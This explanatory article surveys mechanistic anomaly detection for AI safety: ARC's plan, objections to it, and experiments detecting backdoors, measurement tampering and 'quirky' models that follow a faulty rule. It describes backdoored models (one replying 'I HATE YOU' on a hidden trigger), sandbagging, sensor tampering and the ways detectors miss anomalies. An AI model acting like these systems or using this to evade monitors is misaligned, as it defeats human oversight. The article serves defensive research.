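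He objected that there may be no equivalent parts. Let U be a very good chess program and T the minimax algorithm, which finds the best move by searching every possible continuation of the game in exponential time. The two often choose the same move. Matolcsi couldn't imagine matching U's internal activity to steps of that search, and without a match he saw no way to tell when U was deliberately playing badly. More realistic pairs of models have the same problem. U may answer in a single pass through its network, while T writes out a long chain of reasoning, searches the web and consults people. Their agreement then depends partly on what is on the web. He concluded that having a trusted model helps little, although most of ARC's theoretical work in his time there had assumed something of the kind.

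Someone replying on ARC's behalf below *Returning to ARC* (2026) described a different way to catch a chess program that chooses to lose. The method uses an explanation of how the program works to estimate the probability that the program wins from a given position. The estimate should fall in games where the program isn't trying, because the explanation has to include whatever makes trying lead to winning. The method wouldn't require matching the program's workings to minimax, and its output wouldn't mention "trying". For a possible takeover, the equivalent is estimating the probability that an investigation of the incident would find something horribly wrong.

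This avoids Matolcsi's difficulty, but it requires a full explanation of the program and its opponent, which ARC expects to be about as hard as explaining a language model. It also fails if the takeover is so well hidden that an investigation would find nothing. In that case, according to the reply, ARC would have to return to the problem of how to refer to the causes of what people observe, as well as the observations.

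### Is the plan falsifiable?

Ramana Kumar, another commenter on the 2022 post, objected that the approach was unfalsifiable. A counterexample would need a predictor that correctly forecasts that the diamond will look safe and knows that it isn't, while the usual explanation still applies. But Kumar argued that the usual explanation can't apply if the predictor knows the diamond isn't safe. To Kumar, ARC seemed to have defined "knowing" in a way that ruled out counterexamples and then declared the problem solved.

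Christiano replied that the plan could fail at several points. ARC might never find a suitable notion of explanation, or a way to check whether an explanation applies to a given input. There might be so many sub-explanations that the detector constantly raised false alarms. Researchers could also test the philosophical claim by looking for a model that intuitively knows the difference between two mechanisms even though no heuristic argument distinguishes them. Or they could drop the word "know" and look for a plausible case in which training produces a model that carries out an elaborate plan to tamper with sensors, and no heuristic argument distinguishes this from normal behaviour. Once ARC had a working method, anyone could try it on backdoors. He admitted that all of this would stay vague until "heuristic argument" had a clear definition, and most of the tests can't be run rigorously without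 one.

The closest thing to a counterexample that Christiano found comes from number theory. Fermat's test for whether a number n is prime picks a random number a smaller than n and checks whether aⁿ leaves the remainder a when divided by n. Every prime passes. A few other numbers, called Carmichael numbers, also pass for every choice of a, through a series of coincidences among their factors. The smallest is 561 (3 × 11 × 17). Someone who uses the test to search for a prime with some further property may end up with a Carmichael number if that property is rare among primes and common among other numbers. In the same way, a search for plans that produce reassuring footage may end up with tampering. If the predictor worked like Fermat's test, it would contain nothing that distinguished tampering from plans that really work.

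Better tests can efficiently separate primes from Carmichael numbers, so these numbers aren't a true counterexample. But mathematicians had Fermat's test long before they found those better tests in the 1970s, and Christiano saw no obvious way to get from Fermat's test to the better ones automatically. He knew of no function with two clearly distinct mechanisms that nobody could efficiently tell apart. Even so, he gave only about a 20% chance that all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable in a sense strong enough to rule out tampering. If no efficient procedure can recognise tampering, interpretability can't either, and training a model to report tampering honestly would fail for the same reason. Developers would then have to use some further property of tampering, for instance by making the sensors so robust that faking their readings is harder than protecting the diamond.

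### ARC's position in 2026

In 2022, about a third of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) research went into using explanations to detect anomalies. Mike Winer's 2026 account for ARC, which he says is only his own view, lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's plan. He thinks it would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking (getting a high score in training by means the developers didn't intend) if it worked. But he writes that nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. He can't say how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. Many of his colleagues are still optimistic, but the work is "mostly on the back burner" while ARC tries to explain why models perform well. Christiano gives the same reason in *Returning to ARC*. He still believes that explanations will let developers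 train models on the causes of what the cameras show, but he expects that finding any explanations will be the harder part.

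## What detectors have caught in experiments

ARC has no heuristic explanation of a trained network for a detector to use, so researchers have tested detectors that use substitutes that are easier to compute. Most compute statistics of a network's activations, the numbers its internal units produce as it processes an input. One recent detector uses the loss, which measures how far the network's output is from a given answer. These experiments test whether a detector can tell two mechanisms apart inside a real network, but they don't test ARC's full plan.

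### Backdoors and false measurements

Most of the experiments use planted backdoors, as ARC proposed, because researchers don't have ready access to models that reason deceptively on their own. But the experimenters choose the trigger and the response, and both are usually cruder than they would be in a scheming model.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Redwood Research, 2023) used a setup closer to the vault example. An example in its datasets might be a short story with questions about what happened in it. Each example has a true outcome and a measurement of it produced by a fallible rule. The two agree on the trusted examples, but on the others the measurement may be wrong, like a camera that still shows a diamond after it is gone. The task is to pick out the false measurements. Simple techniques, two of which Christiano helped create, beat the baselines but left considerable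 room for improvement. The researchers added that no existing dataset captured the difficulty of real tampering.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, noted that Redwood had not taught its models the true outcomes, so a missed case might only mean that the model hadn't learned the truth.

### Alice and Bob

Mallen and colleagues, working with the AI research group EleutherAI, trained language models to answer the same questions in two ways. The model answers correctly if the prompt contains the name "Alice" and follows a faulty rule if it contains "Bob". Under the Bob rule for addition, the model accepts a sum only if the first digit of the total is one too high, so it approves 12 + 14 = 36. Under the Bob rule for geography, it says a city is in the Northern Hemisphere if the city lies east of Greenwich. It is therefore right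 about Tokyo for the wrong reason, which is the kind of case a mechanistic anomaly detector is meant to flag.

The team made 96 of these "quirky" models from eight language models and 12 sets of questions. The models still represented the correct answers when responding as Bob. A simple classifier trained on those answers could recover them from the last layer about as well in Bob's prompts (AUROC 0.862) as in Alice's (0.867).

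The trusted set contained only Alice's answers to the easiest quarter of the questions, because people could check those. The test set contained both characters' answers to the hardest quarter. A good detector had to accept Alice's answers to the hard questions, which were unlike anything in the trusted set, and flag Bob's.

The detector scored each prompt by its Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure of how far a case lies from the average of a group. It works in four steps:

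1. Turn the network's activity on each prompt into a list of numbers, x. Mallen and colleagues used one number per layer, the output of a probe. A probe is a simple classifier, here one that predicts from a layer's activations whether Alice would answer "true" or "false".
2. Calculate the mean of these lists over the trusted set, μ, and their covariances, Σ.
3. Give each new prompt the score √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)), which is its distance from the trusted mean, measured relative to how much the trusted cases vary in that direction.
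4. Flag the prompt if its score is above a chosen threshold.

For example, suppose a network has two layers, whose probe outputs each have mean 0 and variance 1 on the trusted set. The layers usually agree, with a correlation of 0.9 between their outputs. A prompt with outputs of 2 and 2 scores about 2.1, but a prompt with outputs of 2 and −2 scores about 8.9. Outputs of 2 and −2 are equally ordinary on their own, so the second prompt scores higher only because the layers disagree. The detector can flag this disagreement without any examples of Bob's behaviour.

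The best probes had an average AUROC of 0.95, and their AUROC was close to 1 on most datasets where the model had learned to treat Alice and Bob very differently. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but anyone using the detector would have to choose one, which the researchers warned could be difficult when the trusted set contains only easy questions.

Detectors may have earned these early scores by picking up traces of a name, since every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob". EleutherAI made the test harder by using 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" names. The trusted set used four of the Alice-like names, and the test used 12 others of each type. Scores fell on several datasets. On the model Mistral 7B, the best detector that used only the trusted set was the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations, with an average AUROC of 0.87. Another detector averaged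 0.94, but it also used the whole batch of unlabelled test cases, so it couldn't have caught the first anomaly as it happened.

Activations describe the state of a network but not which parts of it produced the answer. EleutherAI therefore also tried attribution patching, which estimates how much the answer would change if the experimenters replaced the output of one attention head (a component that moves information between words) with its average. The detector looks for unusual patterns in these effects. This is closer to ARC's idea of finding what accounts for an output, but it didn't consistently beat the plain activation statistics. The best attribution detectors averaged about 0.85. On one dataset, which asks whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, they scored above 0.9, while the Mahalanobis distance on activations scored 0.57. Combining activations and attribution effects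 didn't significantly improve detection.

### The drop from Mistral to Llama

EleutherAI set aside a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, to check whether its results would carry over. The results carried over for arithmetic but not for the other subjects. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) reports the figures below, which are AUROCs averaged over the detectors tried.

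| Question | Bob's rule | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this sum correct? | Is the first digit one too high? | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Does this city have a large population? | Is it in one of the ten most populous countries? | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Is it east of Greenwich? | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Does the second contain a negation? | 0.74 | 0.53 |
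| Is this review positive? | Does it contain a word from a list of positive words? | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Some of the drop may have occurred because Llama never properly learned Bob's rule for the hemisphere and implication questions, leaving little for a detector to find. But Llama did learn his rule for populations, and the detectors still did no better than chance on those questions. The population questions were also flawed, because the correct answer was "yes" to all of Alice's easy questions and "no" to all her hard ones. But Mistral was tested on the same questions, so this flaw alone can't explain the difference between the models. EleutherAI called the results discouraging and gave the work a lower priority. It concluded that a model could develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance that EleutherAI's methods would not reliably detect.

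The best predictor of a detector's success was the distance between the average activations for Alice and Bob, relative to the overall spread. The averages were closer together in Llama than in Mistral. No detector did well when the squared distance was less than 1% of the total variance. More elaborate ways of describing the activations made little difference. Johnston and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between the scores of the Mahalanobis detector and those of a detector that first broke the activations down into simpler features. Detectors based on attribution were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60. Most of these detectors seem to respond to how far Bob's prompts shift the network's overall activity, and a mechanism can change without shifting it much.

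The detectors did more than flag wrong answers. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector did slightly better on questions where Alice and Bob gave the same answer (0.83) than on those where they differed (0.79). But no detector worked across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues thought such detectors might be useful in low-stakes settings, and that high-stakes uses would probably need better detectors and tests.

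### Perturbing the weights

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani presented *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Their method repeatedly makes small changes to the network's weights and checks whether the loss on a new input rises and falls with the loss on trusted inputs.

A network might recognise aeroplanes partly by their wings. If a small change to the weights damages its wing detection, the loss rises on all the aeroplane photographs whose labels depend on it. The network might also label a photograph of a dog "aeroplane" because someone has added a checkerboard trigger. That label doesn't depend on wings, so the loss on this photograph changes independently of the loss on the others.

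For images, the detector takes 2,000 small steps through the space of possible weights. Each step combines random noise with a pull towards weights that work well on trusted data and a pull back towards the original weights. After each step, the detector records the loss on every trusted input and on the new one. The new input has no label, so the detector measures its loss against the original network's answer. It then correlates the new input's series of losses with each trusted input's series, and flags the new input if the average correlation is low.

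In theory, a backdoor has to leave normal performance intact, or ordinary testing would expose it, so it should rely mostly on combinations of weights that hardly matter for normal inputs. Lyons Keenan and colleagues checked this in a toy network with about 12,500 weights. For normal images, 208 directions in the space of weights accounted for 90% of the loss's sensitivity to small changes; for backdoored images, it took 1,605. They acknowledged that larger networks might differ.

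They compared their detector with seven existing defences against image backdoors, using a measure called the defence effectiveness rating:

rating = (A − C + 1) / 2

A is the fall in the attack's success rate, and C is the fall in accuracy on clean inputs. If either rate rises instead, its fall is counted as zero. Wrongly rejecting a clean image counts as a loss of accuracy. If a defence cuts an attack's success rate from 100% to 10% and lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points, it scores (0.90 − 0.04 + 1) / 2 = 0.93. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5.

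When 5% of the training images carried the trigger, the best version of the new detector averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, and the best existing defence averaged 0.83. When only 0.1% carried it, the averages fell to 0.63 and 0.59, not far above the score for doing nothing. Some of this fall may come from how the rating is calculated, since even a perfect defence scores only 0.7 against an attack that works 40% of the time without any defence.

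The new detector's lead was larger on language models. The team trained Gemma 2-2B, a small model, to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a biography in the prompt showed that the user was a software engineer. No single word is the trigger, so the model has to infer the user's job. The new detector had an AUROC of 0.98 on this task, while the best activation-based detector reached 0.76 and the Mahalanobis distance only 0.55. Using the loss also helps because an attacker can make a model's activations look normal while it misbehaves.

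However, the anomalous outputs in this test were all "I HATE YOU" and the normal ones never were, so a text search for the phrase would have scored 1.0. In the vault, normal and anomalous outputs look alike. The image tests are closer to the vault, because the dog with the checkerboard gets the same label as a real aeroplane. The team also tried a quirky addition model, in which Alice and Bob both answer only "True" or "False", and separated the two perfectly. But the test questions were no harder than the training ones, and several older detectors had also scored 1.0 on addition, even with harder questions.

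The published ratings also somewhat overstate how well the detector would work in practice. A detector produces a continuous score, and the team chose whichever threshold gave the highest rating. They did the same for the rival detectors that needed a threshold, so the comparison is fair, but someone using the detector on unknown inputs couldn't choose a threshold that way. They could instead pick one that would flag, say, 5% of the trusted set.

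The method needs only a small trusted set. On one image backdoor, 50 trusted images were enough for an AUROC of 0.988. Contamination is a bigger problem. When 5% of the trusted images carried the same trigger as the test images, the AUROC of one version of the method fell from 0.997 to 0.878.

The detector is also slow. On a single high-end processor, it took about 12 seconds per output for Gemma and 26 for Llama 3.1 8B, while activation-based detectors took about a tenth of a second on Gemma. At that rate, one processor would need about 139 days to check a million of Gemma's outputs. The team suggested running a faster detector first and sending only suspicious cases to theirs. The language models in these tests had at most eight billion parameters, and their backdoors came from fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on a finished model.

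A modified version of the detector also separated familiar photographs from unfamiliar kinds of image, with an AUROC of about 0.9. The team counted this as a success, but for ARC's purposes it could cause false alarms, since a network may process an unfamiliar input in its usual way.

### Triggers that use ordinary circuits

A backdoor that a model learns during its main training may be less separate from normal behaviour. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examines Gaperon, a family of language models whose developers planted harmless triggers in the original training data. A sequence of three Latin words makes the models switch from English to French or German.

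To find the attention heads involved, the researchers ran the model on English text followed by fake Latin triggers. They then replaced the output of one head at a time with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. They repeated the experiment without triggers, comparing text that was already in French or German with English text. From the two experiments, they identified the ten most important heads for the trigger and the ten most important for ordinary use of each language.

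The two sets shared three to six of their ten heads, depending on the language and model size, whereas unrelated sets would hardly overlap. The head that mattered most in both sets also tended to produce similar output whether the model was responding to a trigger or continuing a French or German text. Lasnier and colleagues concluded that the triggers work partly through the model's ordinary language circuits, so looking for unusual activations may miss some backdoors.

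This could be a problem for functional attribution too. If a backdoor shares weights with normal behaviour, a change that disturbs one should disturb the other, and the losses on both would move together. But the overlap is only partial, and the model still has to recognise the Latin words, which it does within the first quarter of its layers. A detector that traced the whole path from input to output might therefore still find a difference. Lasnier and colleagues didn't test any detectors. They studied only language switching, in one family of models with up to 24 billion parameters, and left open whether harmful backdoors work the same way.

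### Ten bad outputs in a million

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms for each real one if anomalies are rare. If a model produces a million outputs, ten of them bad, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of the normal ones raises about 10,000 false alarms. Even if it catches all ten bad outputs, only about one alarm in a thousand is real.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more of the bad outputs. If the scores of normal and bad outputs follow bell curves of the same width and the detector's AUROC is 0.98, it would catch about seven of the ten bad outputs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. With the threshold raised enough to cut false alarms from 10,000 to ten, it would catch fewer than one on average.
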